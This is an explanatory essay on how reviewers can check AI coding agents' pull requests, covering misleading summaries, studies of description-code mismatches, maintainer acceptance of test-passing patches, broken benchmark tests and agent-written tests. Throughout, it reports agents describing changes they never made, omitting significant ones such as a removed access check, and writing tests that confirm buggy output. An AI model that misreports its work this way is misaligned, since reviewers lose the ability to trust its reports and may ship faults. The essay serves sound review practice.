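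Field studies inside companies have tested kinds of AI help other than summaries. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) identified automatic summaries of complex pull requests as an opportunity, but its field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar compared two versions of an AI reviewing tool, one that offered its review upfront and one that waited for questions. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) deals with AI-written patches that respond to reviewers' comments.

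*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) studied the introduction of a bot that writes review comments. Developers accepted 73.8% of the bot's comments, but the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. In one project, the time fell by almost half. These mixed results are a good reason not to assume that more AI text makes reviews faster.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the summary. To do that, an experiment would have to give reviewers the same changes, with a summary for a randomly chosen half, and record both the minutes spent and the faults missed. If a summary halves the reading time because people stop opening the diff, closing times will show the time saved but not any faults missed as a result.

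In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. They gave more priority to inspecting the tests, checking the surrounding code and running the program. If they do what they report, a summary can help them decide what to inspect, but it won't replace much of the inspection.

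### When every sentence is true

Suppose a business lets customers download their invoices as CSV, a simple spreadsheet format. A developer asks an agent to also offer JSON, another common data format. The agent submits the diff below, in which a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign marks an added one.

```diff
-def export_invoices(user, account_id):
-    account = get_account(account_id, owner=user)
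+def export_invoices(user, account_id, fmt="csv"):
+    account = get_account(account_id)
     rows = load_invoices(account)
+    if fmt == "json":
+        return to_json(rows)
     return to_csv(rows)
```

Its summary reads: "Adds an optional format setting to the invoice export. Customers can now download invoices as JSON. CSV remains the default."

All three sentences in the summary are true, but they leave out that the agent removed "owner=user", which limited the lookup to accounts belonging to the person asking. Unless other code makes the same check, any customer who enters someone else's account number can now download that person's invoices. A test in which customers download their own invoices in both formats will still pass.

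A model could easily arrive at this summary, because four of the six changed lines concern the new format, which is what the developer asked for, and the other two look like tidying. Telling the agent to mention anything important may not help, because an agent that understood the purpose of "owner=user" would probably have kept it. A reviewer might well spot the problem in six lines but could easily miss it in a diff of 600 lines, where they are also most tempted to rely on the summary.

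OpenAI researchers faced a similar difficulty with books. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a way for people to train and judge a summarising model without reading whole novels. The model, a version of GPT-3, summarised short passages, then summarised the combined summaries, and repeated this until one short summary covered the whole book. At each step, people compared a summary only with the text the model had just condensed. The researchers estimated that collecting the same training data from people who read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

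For the final test, two people read each of 40 new books. The readers gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, and on average they rated its summaries well below those written by people. The model's summaries generally included important events but often left out important details.

Summarising in steps causes some of the problems. If the model drops a detail from a passage summary, people judging the later steps can't see that it is missing. Wu and colleagues give the example of small signs of growing love or resentment, each too minor for a chapter summary, that together form a major theme of the book. Missing context also causes errors. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, summarised this as a marriage proposal.

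The invoice diff has both problems. The lost check is a small part of the diff, and the code that gives "owner=user" its meaning is in another file.

Wu and colleagues point out that when a summary is built from earlier summaries, a reader can trace an isolated fact back through them to the original text. Links from a pull request summary to the code similarly help a reviewer check what the summary includes, but they don't lead to lines that the summary omits.

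To find an omission, a person or tool has to start from the diff, match each changed line to a summary sentence that covers it, and pass any unmatched lines to the reviewer. In the invoice example, those are the two account-lookup lines. This works only if the sentences are specific. "Updates the invoice export" would cover all six lines, so the check wouldn't find the omission.

### How often descriptions and code disagree

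Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches in 23,247 closed pull requests from five agents. All came from public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. The researchers gave the title and description of each pull request a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

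The scope part measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. The file-type part measures whether the pull request changes the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. The last part measures whether the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix or a new feature. Gong and colleagues flagged every pull request that scored below 0.61.

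The weights determine which errors the score can catch. If a description mentions new tests that the diff doesn't contain, and this lowers the file-type part to 0, the total is at most 0.60 and the method flags the description. A description that is far too short for its diff and gets 0 for scope can still total 0.70, which is not flagged. The invoice summary would probably score close to 1, because its length suits a six-line diff, it mentions no missing files, it reads like a description of a new feature, and no part of the score compares its sentences with the code.

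The method flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. To check the flags, two of the researchers read 600 pull requests and judged whether each description matched its code. The flags had a precision of 0.742, so about a quarter were false alarms, and a recall of 0.548, so the method missed nearly half of the clear mismatches.

Taken at face value, those figures imply about 300 real mismatches among the 406 flags and about 550 in the whole collection, or 2.4%. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the whole range of scores, which probably gave too little weight to the high-scoring majority, where missed cases would be. They also counted partial mismatches as matches when they tested the score. The 1.7% is best read as the share of descriptions with fairly blatant mismatches, not as the error rate of agents' descriptions.

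The researchers classified 432 pull requests whose descriptions were partly or wholly wrong, and found eight types of mismatch. The most common, at 45.4%, was the phantom change, in which the description claims something that the diff doesn't contain. Another 22.0% of the descriptions left out significant changes, and 18.8% had generic or unfinished text. Omissions may be more common than this suggests, because the researchers used the score to select many of the pull requests they read, and it detects omissions poorly.

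The most common type of mismatch differed by agent. Phantom changes made up 74.0% of GitHub Copilot's mismatches, while understated scope made up 52.8% of Cursor's. Some phantom changes may be abandoned work. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". In such cases, the description is a plan the agent never carried out, which a reviewer will see as soon as they open the diff. Understated scope is less common in these figures but more dangerous, because nothing in the description prompts the reviewer to look for the changes it leaves out.

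### What happened to the flagged pull requests

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. Among those they merged, the flagged ones took an average of 55.8 hours and the others 16.0. Gong and colleagues suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine trust in agents. The breakdown by agent makes the effect look smaller:

| Agent | Flagged | Accepted, flagged | Accepted, not flagged |
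|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Cursor | 31 | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Devin | 11 | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| All five | 406 | 28.3% | 80.0% |
| All except Copilot (calculated from the rows above) | 172 | 62% | 82% |

Copilot supplied 234 of the flagged pull requests, more than half, and maintainers accepted only eight of them. Without Copilot, the gap in acceptance rates shrinks from about 52 percentage points to 20. The differences for Cursor, Devin and Claude Code are too small to distinguish from chance given the number of cases.

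The merge times are even less reliable. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 flagged pull requests that maintainers merged, and those 112 averaged about 34 hours. For the overall average to reach 55.8 hours, the other three must have averaged about 850 hours, or roughly five weeks. Pull requests without a flag averaged about 13 hours in the same breakdown, so a gap remains, but a few very slow cases account for much of the 55.8-hour average. Codex was the only agent with a statistically significant difference (38.6 hours for flagged pull requests against 5.7 for the rest).

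Flagged pull requests still did worse when the researchers used a statistical model to adjust for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But the model can't adjust for everything, and it may have missed whether the agent finished the job. If the agent stopped halfway, the missing work would make the description mismatch the code and also lead maintainers to reject the pull request, so correcting the description wouldn't have changed the outcome.

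Gong and colleagues also write that these mismatches waste around 40 hours per pull request. That figure is the difference in elapsed time between flagged pull requests and the others, and nobody spends most of that time reviewing. The flagged pull requests received fewer reviews and comments.

### Comparing agents with people

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared agents' descriptions of code changes with people's. Each commit, a saved step in a pull request, has its own short message. The researchers had one model write a message from a commit's code changes, then measured how similar in meaning it was to the original message. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. GPT-4o separately graded the original messages, giving agents a median of 4 out of 10 and people 2.

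People scored slightly higher than agents on descriptions of whole pull requests, with a median of 0.88 against 0.86. The researchers compared each description with the commit messages rather than the code. Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe individual steps well but struggle to combine them into an account of the whole. However, the difference is small, and a description could score highly just by repeating the commit messages.

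Similarity is also a poor test of truth. "Rejects negative amounts" and "accepts negative amounts" share a subject and most of their words, so they may get a high similarity score even though one of them must be wrong. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that their scores may not fully capture factual correctness. They cite earlier research that looked directly for invented content and found it in about 20% of generated commit messages. That is more than ten times the share of descriptions that Gong and colleagues flagged, perhaps because a description can contain a false detail and still look normal in its length, file types and task type.

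The length of the commit messages was the best predictor of a high-scoring description. Pham and Ghaleb take this to suggest that agents assemble descriptions from commit messages instead of reasoning about the whole change. If so, a description can repeat the omissions in the commit messages, as happened between the layers of the book summaries. If the commit message for the invoice change is "Add JSON export", a description built from it will also leave out the lost ownership check, and the two texts will match almost perfectly.

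## What passing tests tell a reviewer

Tests are better evidence than a commit message or a summary because they run the code, so the result doesn't depend on how the agent describes its change. The reviewer also gets that result without reading any code.

### Chosen inputs and expected results

METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its *Research Update* (2025) includes 26 test cases, in 10 categories, for one small function from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library. The function returns part of a text without splitting any visible character, which matters because a computer may store a single emoji as several units. One test checks that the word "hello" with the positions 0 and 3 gives "hel". Others use emoji, Hindi and Chinese text, negative positions, or an end position beyond the last character.

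The tests are thorough for such a small function, but they cover a tiny share of the possible inputs. METR also prints an agent's version of the function, which raises an error if the caller supplies something other than text. The maintainer's version has no such check. The tests supply only text, so they can't show whether this difference would break a program that uses the function.

A bug fix needs two kinds of test, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how that benchmark uses both. One kind fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. Regression tests pass before and after the fix, and check that the rest of the program still works. An agent that changed nothing would pass every regression test, so if the only evidence in a work report is that the existing tests still pass, the reviewer doesn't yet know whether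 the agent fixed the bug.

Tests can miss whole kinds of fault because nobody wrote a test for them. A test for the missing ownership check in the invoice export would have to request another customer's invoice and check that the request is refused. GPT-5.5's repair of the function that records processor measurements passed its tests but changed the format of the function's output file. Speed also has to be measured separately. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged performance fixes written by agents and found that nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse.

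Some tests run the code without checking the result. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik (2026) classified 80.2% of agents' changes to test files as having weak checks or no explicit ones. The number of tests in a pull request is therefore a poor guide to how much they verify.

A team can write tests for file formats, access rules and speed, but not for whether a colleague will understand the code next year or whether the new function belongs in that part of the program, because there is no output to compare. Automated style checkers catch a few related problems, such as unused variables and overlong functions, but someone has to read the code to judge the rest.

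### How much a pass should count

The value of a pass depends on how often a bad change would have passed as well. Suppose that before running the tests, a reviewer gives a change a probability g of being acceptable. Acceptable changes pass with probability a, and unacceptable ones with probability b. Of all changes, a share ag is acceptable and passes, while a share b(1 − g) is unacceptable and passes anyway. The probability that a passing change is acceptable is therefore:

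probability after a pass = ag / (ag + b(1 − g))

For example, an agent might submit 1,000 changes, half of which are acceptable, so g is 0.5. A strong test suite passes 95% of the acceptable changes and 10% of the unacceptable ones. A weak suite passes 98% of the acceptable changes and 80% of the unacceptable ones.

| | Strong suite | Weak suite |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable changes that pass | 475 of 500 | 490 of 500 |
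| Unacceptable changes that pass | 50 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| All changes that pass | 525 | 890 |
| Probability that a passing change is acceptable | 90% | 55% |

With the weak suite, a pass barely raises the reviewer's estimate above the starting 50%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio of a to b, which is 9.5 for the strong suite and about 1.2 for the weak one. If the two rates were equal, the reviewer could ignore the result.

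The share of changes that are acceptable before testing also matters. If only 200 of the 1,000 changes were acceptable, the strong suite would pass 190 of those and 80 of the other 800, so about 70% of the passing changes would be acceptable. A pass from the same suite is therefore less reliable when the agent is working on something it usually gets wrong.

A team can estimate g from earlier changes that someone read in full and that the same agent wrote. It is harder to estimate b. The mutation score helps, because a suite that detects 90% of planted faults misses the other 10%. But planted faults are mostly small mistakes in what the code computes, and reviewers also reject changes for other reasons.

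Those other reasons limit what any suite can achieve. Suppose 300 of the 500 unacceptable changes give wrong results, and the remaining 200 work correctly but duplicate existing code or are too tangled to maintain. The strong suite passes 30 of the changes with wrong results. It also passes 190 of the other 200, the same 95% as for acceptable changes, because they behave correctly. The probability that a passing change is acceptable drops from 90% to 68%. If the team added tests until no wrong result got through, that probability would rise only to 71%.

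### How maintainers judged patches that had passed

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept a patch that passes the tests. Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush asked maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified whether they would merge patches that AI agents had written for the benchmark.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). Together they reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 issues. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

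The maintainers worked on GitHub and followed their normal practice, with two exceptions. They had no access to the projects' automated checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. METR also asked them not to object if a patch lacked tests of its own, which favoured the agents because a maintainer would normally ask for some.

Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough to merge, so as a baseline METR had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's merge rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. This adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written patches about as often as good human-written ones.

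After the adjustment, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automated test scores, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. The adjusted gap was smallest for scikit-learn (18 points) and largest for pytest (43 points). A single maintainer judged the pytest patches, so part of that difference may come from one person's standards.

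METR's two average gaps give approximate values for the formula. Averaged over the five models, about 58% of attempts passed the tests, and maintainers would have merged about 33% of all attempts after the adjustment. If no acceptable patch failed the tests, as METR assumed in its main analysis, then g is 0.33, a is 1 and b is about 0.36. A pass raised the probability that a patch was mergeable from about 33% to 58%. That gain is useful, but few teams would merge code unread with a 58% chance that it is acceptable.

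The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, perhaps because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A reviewer would expect tests to miss quality problems but to catch a failed fix. Yet The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to failures of basic function, even though those patches had passed every test.

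The reasons patches fell short also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. More of Claude Opus 4's unsuccessful patches had poor quality as their main fault, and fewer failed the tests. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. A reviewer who learned which faults to look for in one model's passing patches could therefore look for the wrong ones in another's.

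METR also asked maintainers how close each patch was to something they could merge. The results hardly changed when it counted every patch that was more than 80% of the way there as a success, which suggests that maintainers weren't rejecting patches mainly over problems that would take a minute to correct. About 85% of the human-written patches were at least 80% of the way there, so this wasn't a demanding standard.

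### What the comparison leaves open

The agents in METR's study had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments, revises the patch and submits it again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write mergeable code, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. But the comments that guide a revision ordinarily come from someone who has read the patch.

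The patches in METR's sample were also short; the human-written solutions changed about 17 lines on average, which a maintainer can read in a few minutes. Reviewers are more likely to want to rely on tests instead of reading the code when a change runs to hundreds of lines.

METR's smaller 2025 study, which preceded this one, used solutions averaging more than 500 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the maintainers' tests. METR's own researchers reviewed 15 attempts and judged none of them ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated very roughly that a person would need 26 minutes to bring a passing attempt up to standard, about a third of the time the original task took, so a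 passing attempt evidently saved a lot of work.

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran SonarQube, an automated code checker, on 1,210 merged bug fixes that agents had written for Python projects, and reports that a merge doesn't reliably reflect the quality of the code either. METR's maintainers may have overlooked faults in some of the patches they accepted, in which case the true gap would be wider.

The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones are much more capable. The Decoder reports that, according to Becker, AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even gaps of two to ten times can close quickly. The closest newer evidence comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark they built with maintainers of 36 open-source projects. The maintainers wrote down what they would require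 before merging a solution to each task. Tests check much of the required behaviour, and a language model grades qualities such as readability. A solution that fails any "blocking" requirement scores zero, and other solutions receive a weighted score.

In one task, the agent had to send all the warnings in a C++ program through a single new function. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the others directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test that compares the output would pass. But if another developer later redirects the new function to a file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. Under the maintainer's criteria, this was a reason not to merge.

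Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) uses larger tasks and stricter requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, while the other six models it compared scored below 30%. Since no solution can earn more than full marks, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts must have met every blocking requirement, and the share is probably higher.

These scores can't replace METR's comparison. They combine tests with other requirements, so they don't show how many solutions passed the tests but failed on something else, and the tasks are much harder than typical bug fixes. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the subject and ran the evaluation itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which lists results from an earlier version, takes them from Cognition's leaderboard, so it isn't an independent check. The scores suggest that the best models of late 2026 still often fall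 short of what maintainers want on demanding tasks, but they don't show whether the 24-point gap on ordinary bug fixes has narrowed.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail a change that a reviewer ought to accept. OpenAI looked for such cases by auditing 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts at each. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI estimates that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

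In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of programs, recognise a newer way of declaring types. The original developer had written a helper function called get_annotation, and the tests load it by name, but the issue never mentions that name. An agent that solved the problem but gave its helper a different name would fail before the tests examined any diagrams.

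In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description hadn't requested. In one case, a developer had fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function with one pull request. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but its tests cover all three, so agents often fixed the described fault and failed because of the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark if all the others are sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives a lower estimate of 5% to 10% for the whole benchmark. OpenAI's figure is more persuasive because it rests on close reading by several engineers, but OpenAI also has products that compete on the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic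 reason to dismiss a test on which its rivals score well.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and audited it later in 2026. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that people had checked the benchmark's tests for relevance and flakiness (passing or failing unpredictably), but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

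The flaws can be very small. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Other tests had weak coverage, which lets an incomplete solution pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the main problem engineers chose most often, while the supervised AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

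Overly strict tests lower a, the share of acceptable changes that pass, and this mostly affects what a failure means. Suppose the strong suite from the earlier example gains some overly strict tests and now passes only 60% of acceptable changes. A passing change is still acceptable 86% of the time, but the share of failing changes that are acceptable rises from 5% to 31%. A reviewer who automatically sends back every failure will reject a lot of good work, and an agent may then rewrite correct code to satisfy a test that checks an incidental detail.

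This is probably less common in everyday work than in the benchmarks, where the agent can't see the tests. In a normal project, the agent can read the existing tests and see which names and formats they require. When it does happen there, the usual cause is a deliberate change in behaviour. If a developer asks for prices with two decimal places, a test that checks for "£5" will fail on a correct change, and someone has to decide whether the test or the code is out of date.

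OpenAI's audit also suggests that METR's 24-point gap is somewhat too large, because METR's main analysis assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR checked 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid one for only one issue. But the sample was small and not random, and OpenAI's figures suggest that tests reject valid patches more often than that. The finding that maintainers rejected many passing patches would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the patches that failed.

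### Where tests can replace most of the reading

Tests take work to write, but METR points out that they are reusable, run quickly and need no manual review. A team that trusts its suite can run it on every version an agent produces, even if the agent tries 20 overnight. Test results are also more consistent than people's judgements. The same tests on the same code normally give the same result, whereas the maintainers in METR's 2026 study rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had once merged.

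Tests can also exercise code that the reviewer never opens. Suppose an agent changes a function so that it returns dates as "7 October" instead of "2026-10-07". The three-line diff looks fine. A payroll program in another folder relies on the old format and stops working. A careful reviewer could easily miss this because the payroll code isn't in the diff, but a regression test for the payroll program would fail.

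Careful readers miss things in the diff too. When Cognition audited its benchmark, it often found that solutions from the projects' own code mishandled subtle edge cases. One of its AI agents found a security vulnerability in a project's existing code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers after people had confirmed it.

A reviewer can rely on tests most when the change is a port, which rewrites a program in another language or replaces a library while keeping the program's behaviour the same. The old program provides the correct answers, so nobody has to work them out. The team can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs, using as many inputs as it has time for.

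Cognition describes a task of this kind from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The agent has to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks of connected points. The tests compare the new code with NetworkX on many kinds of network, including empty ones and ones with isolated points. A separate test requires the new code to run at least 5,000 times faster. Together, these tests cover most of what the task asks for, so reading the code line by line would probably tell a reviewer little more about its results.

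Meta released the ProgramBench benchmark in May 2026. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that the agent receives a program it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Another AI agent wrote the tests by experimenting with the original program. The benchmark keeps a test only if the original passes it and a dummy program fails it, which removes tests that almost any program would pass. A solution counts as complete only if it passes every test.

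Even when the tests pass, the new program may differ from the old one in ways that nobody thought to test. People come to depend on undocumented behaviour, such as the order in which a program lists its results. A team porting a working program can reduce this risk by replaying a few weeks of real inputs through both versions. It also needs to watch for effects that don't appear in the output, such as files the new version leaves behind or outside services it contacts. If people are going to maintain the new code, somebody still has to read enough of it to judge the design.

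All of this assumes that the tests existed before the port, or came from the old program, and that the agent couldn't alter them. It also assumes that the team wants the old behaviour. A faithful port of a program with a security hole will have the same hole, and comparing the two programs won't reveal it.

Upgrading a library or replacing a slow routine with a faster one can work in much the same way, if the suite covers the affected code and someone measures the speed. A new feature is different because there is no earlier version to compare it with. The expected results come from someone's understanding of the request, and if that understanding is wrong, the tests and the code can contain the same mistake.

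A strong test suite can show that a program still behaves as before after refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. But refactoring is usually meant to make code easier to understand, and tests don't measure that, so someone has to read the new version to find out whether it is clearer. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers merged 73.5% of the agents' refactoring pull requests it studied. Many of the merged ones added new warnings from Pylint, an automated style checker, though they often removed old ones too.

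## Tests written by the agent under review

When an agent ports or refactors a program, the tests usually exist before it starts. For other changes, the agent often writes tests along with the code. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of agents' commits add or modify test files, compared with 13% of other commits. A reviewer learns less when the agent's own tests pass than when existing tests do, because the agent can make the same mistake in both the code and the test.

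### A test that confirms the bug

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that splits a restaurant bill as evenly as possible. The agent delivers this function and test, with amounts in pence:

```python
def split_bill(pence, people):
    if people < 1:
        raise ValueError("Nobody to pay")
    return [pence // people] * people

def test_split_bill():
    assert split_bill(1000, 3) == [333, 333, 333]
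```

The "//" operator divides and drops any remainder, so three people sharing a £10 bill pay £3.33 each, which leaves the total a penny short. A correct answer, in pence, would be [334, 333, 333]. The test passes because its expected value is the same wrong answer, and the agent can truthfully report that it passes.

The agent may have taken "evenly" to mean that everyone pays exactly the same amount, and written both the code and the test on that basis. Or it may have forgotten about the remainder, run the function and copied the output into the test. The test looks the same either way. Both habits raise the probability, in the previous section's calculation, that an unacceptable change passes.

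*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how writing code first affects the tests that five models write. The models solved short Python problems, and the researchers kept solutions that ran but gave wrong answers. Tests the models wrote before any code exposed 25% of the faults, while tests they wrote after the faulty code exposed about 14%. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help. Both figures are lower because the researchers had excluded the most obvious faults, but it is still striking that the tests written first missed three-quarters of the faults.

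The expected values may be a bigger problem than the choice of inputs. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that models' pass rates were up to 40% higher on tests they had written entirely themselves than on reference tests. When the models generated random inputs and a correct program supplied the expected values, the difference was at most 5%.

A wrong test can also stay in a project long after the review. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past pull requests from the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty changes without seeing the correct versions.

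Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of these tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they would fail if someone fixed the bug. Only 2.4% to 4.8% detected the bug. In one SciPy case, the planted fault reversed a check so that the function raised an error when called with its default settings, and the model wrote a test that required this error.

The procedure made the tests unlikely to detect bugs, because the model had up to six turns to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code. But many test-writing tools work this way and discard any test that still fails. Between 83% and 91% of the tests that protected a bug were still protecting it at the end of the project history the researchers followed. When someone fixes such a bug, the test fails, which makes the fix look like a mistake.

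### Planting faults to check the tests

A reviewer can check a test suite without reading the program by having a tool plant faults and calculate the mutation score:

mutation score = planted faults detected / (faults planted − faults that don't alter behaviour)

For example, a tool might plant six faults in the bill-splitting function, one at a time, and run the agent's single test after each:

| Planted fault | Effect | Does the test fail? |
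|---|---|---|
| Multiply instead of dividing | Each person pays £30 | Yes |
| Keep fractions of a penny | Each person owes 333.33… pence | Yes |
| Return one share too many | Four shares for three people | Yes |
| Reject groups of one as well as zero | A lone diner gets an error | No |
| Delete the check on the number of people | Zero people causes a different error | No |
| Replace "people < 1" with "people <= 0" | None, for whole numbers | Excluded |

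The test detects three of the five faults that matter, so the score is 60%. The two it misses show which tests to add, one with a single diner and one with nobody at the table. If the agent adds both, the score rises to 100%, but the code still leaves the restaurant a penny short.

Mutation testing assumes the current code is correct and measures whether the tests would detect a departure from it. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) reached a similar conclusion from more than 100,000 AI-written tests for Java projects. Mutation scores were informative for comparing models when the code was correct and the tests were meant to catch future bugs. The scores don't apply when the code may already contain the bug, because the method requires every test to pass at the start, which excludes any test that exposes the bug.

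Excluding harmless faults can change the score a lot, but no program can identify them in every case. In Charoosaei and colleagues' study, the projects' own tests detected 58.6% of the faults planted in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and 16.0% in pandas, where the study covered only the code for reading and writing data. For many of the remaining faults, a model failed in eight attempts to write a test that detected them. Excluding those faults raises the scores to about 78%, 74% and 21%. The true scores lie between the two sets of figures, since some of the excluded faults may be real but hard to detect.

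AI-written tests can do well on this measure. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) compared Claude's tests with two collections of human-written tests, using two kinds of mutation testing and two other methods, and found them broadly comparable. This is compatible with Konstantinou and colleagues' results, because a test suite can be good at catching new bugs in working code and still treat an existing bug as correct behaviour.

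Meta has used AI to plant the faults and write the tests. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model plants a fault that imitates a past privacy bug and that no existing test detects. The model then judges whether the fault alters behaviour, and writes a test that fails on the faulty version but passes on the current one. In late 2024, Meta ran the system on 10,795 classes (units of code) from its Android apps. It planted 9,095 faults that the existing tests missed, judged that 4,660 of them altered behaviour, and produced 571 new tests.

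Engineers at two trial events accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed and judged 36% relevant to privacy. If Meta had kept only tests that ran previously untested lines, it would have discarded 277 of the 571 tests. In an earlier trial, engineers said they understood a test better when they saw an example of the fault it was meant to catch. A reviewer could ask an agent to include such an example with each test.

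Those tests all pass on the current code, so they can't reveal a bug in it. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to look for bugs in a proposed change. A model reads the change with its title and summary, infers what the author intended, and lists ways the change could go wrong. It puts those faults into copies of the old version and writes tests that pass on the old version but fail on the faulty copies. Meta then runs the tests on the proposed change. A failure may mean that the author made one of the predicted mistakes, or that the author intended the change in behavior.

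The study covered 22,126 generated tests. Automatic filters removed many of the false alarms, and the team then asked 41 engineers whether they had intended the behaviour a test had flagged. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. Engineers said dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes.

This uses reviewers' time efficiently, since a question about behaviour is much shorter than a diff or a test. However, if an agent wrote the change, it may also have written the title and summary that the model uses to infer the intention. The method also needs an old version to compare with, so it couldn't have found the missing penny in a new function.

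### Rules for every input, and tests the agent can't see

A property-based test states a rule that should hold for all valid inputs, and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. For the bill, one rule is that the shares add up to the total:

```python
assert sum(split_bill(pence, people)) == pence
```

A tool such as Hypothesis, which generates test inputs for Python programs, would soon expose the bug by testing this rule. Splitting one penny between two people breaks the rule, as does splitting £10 among three. The agent can't copy the expected value from the function's output, because the rule doesn't contain one.

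One rule is rarely enough. A function that charged the whole £10 to the first person would also satisfy this one. The developer could add rules that each person must have one share, in whole pence, and that no two shares may differ by more than a penny. Together, these rules determine everything except who pays the extra pennies, and a reviewer could check them without reading the function's code.

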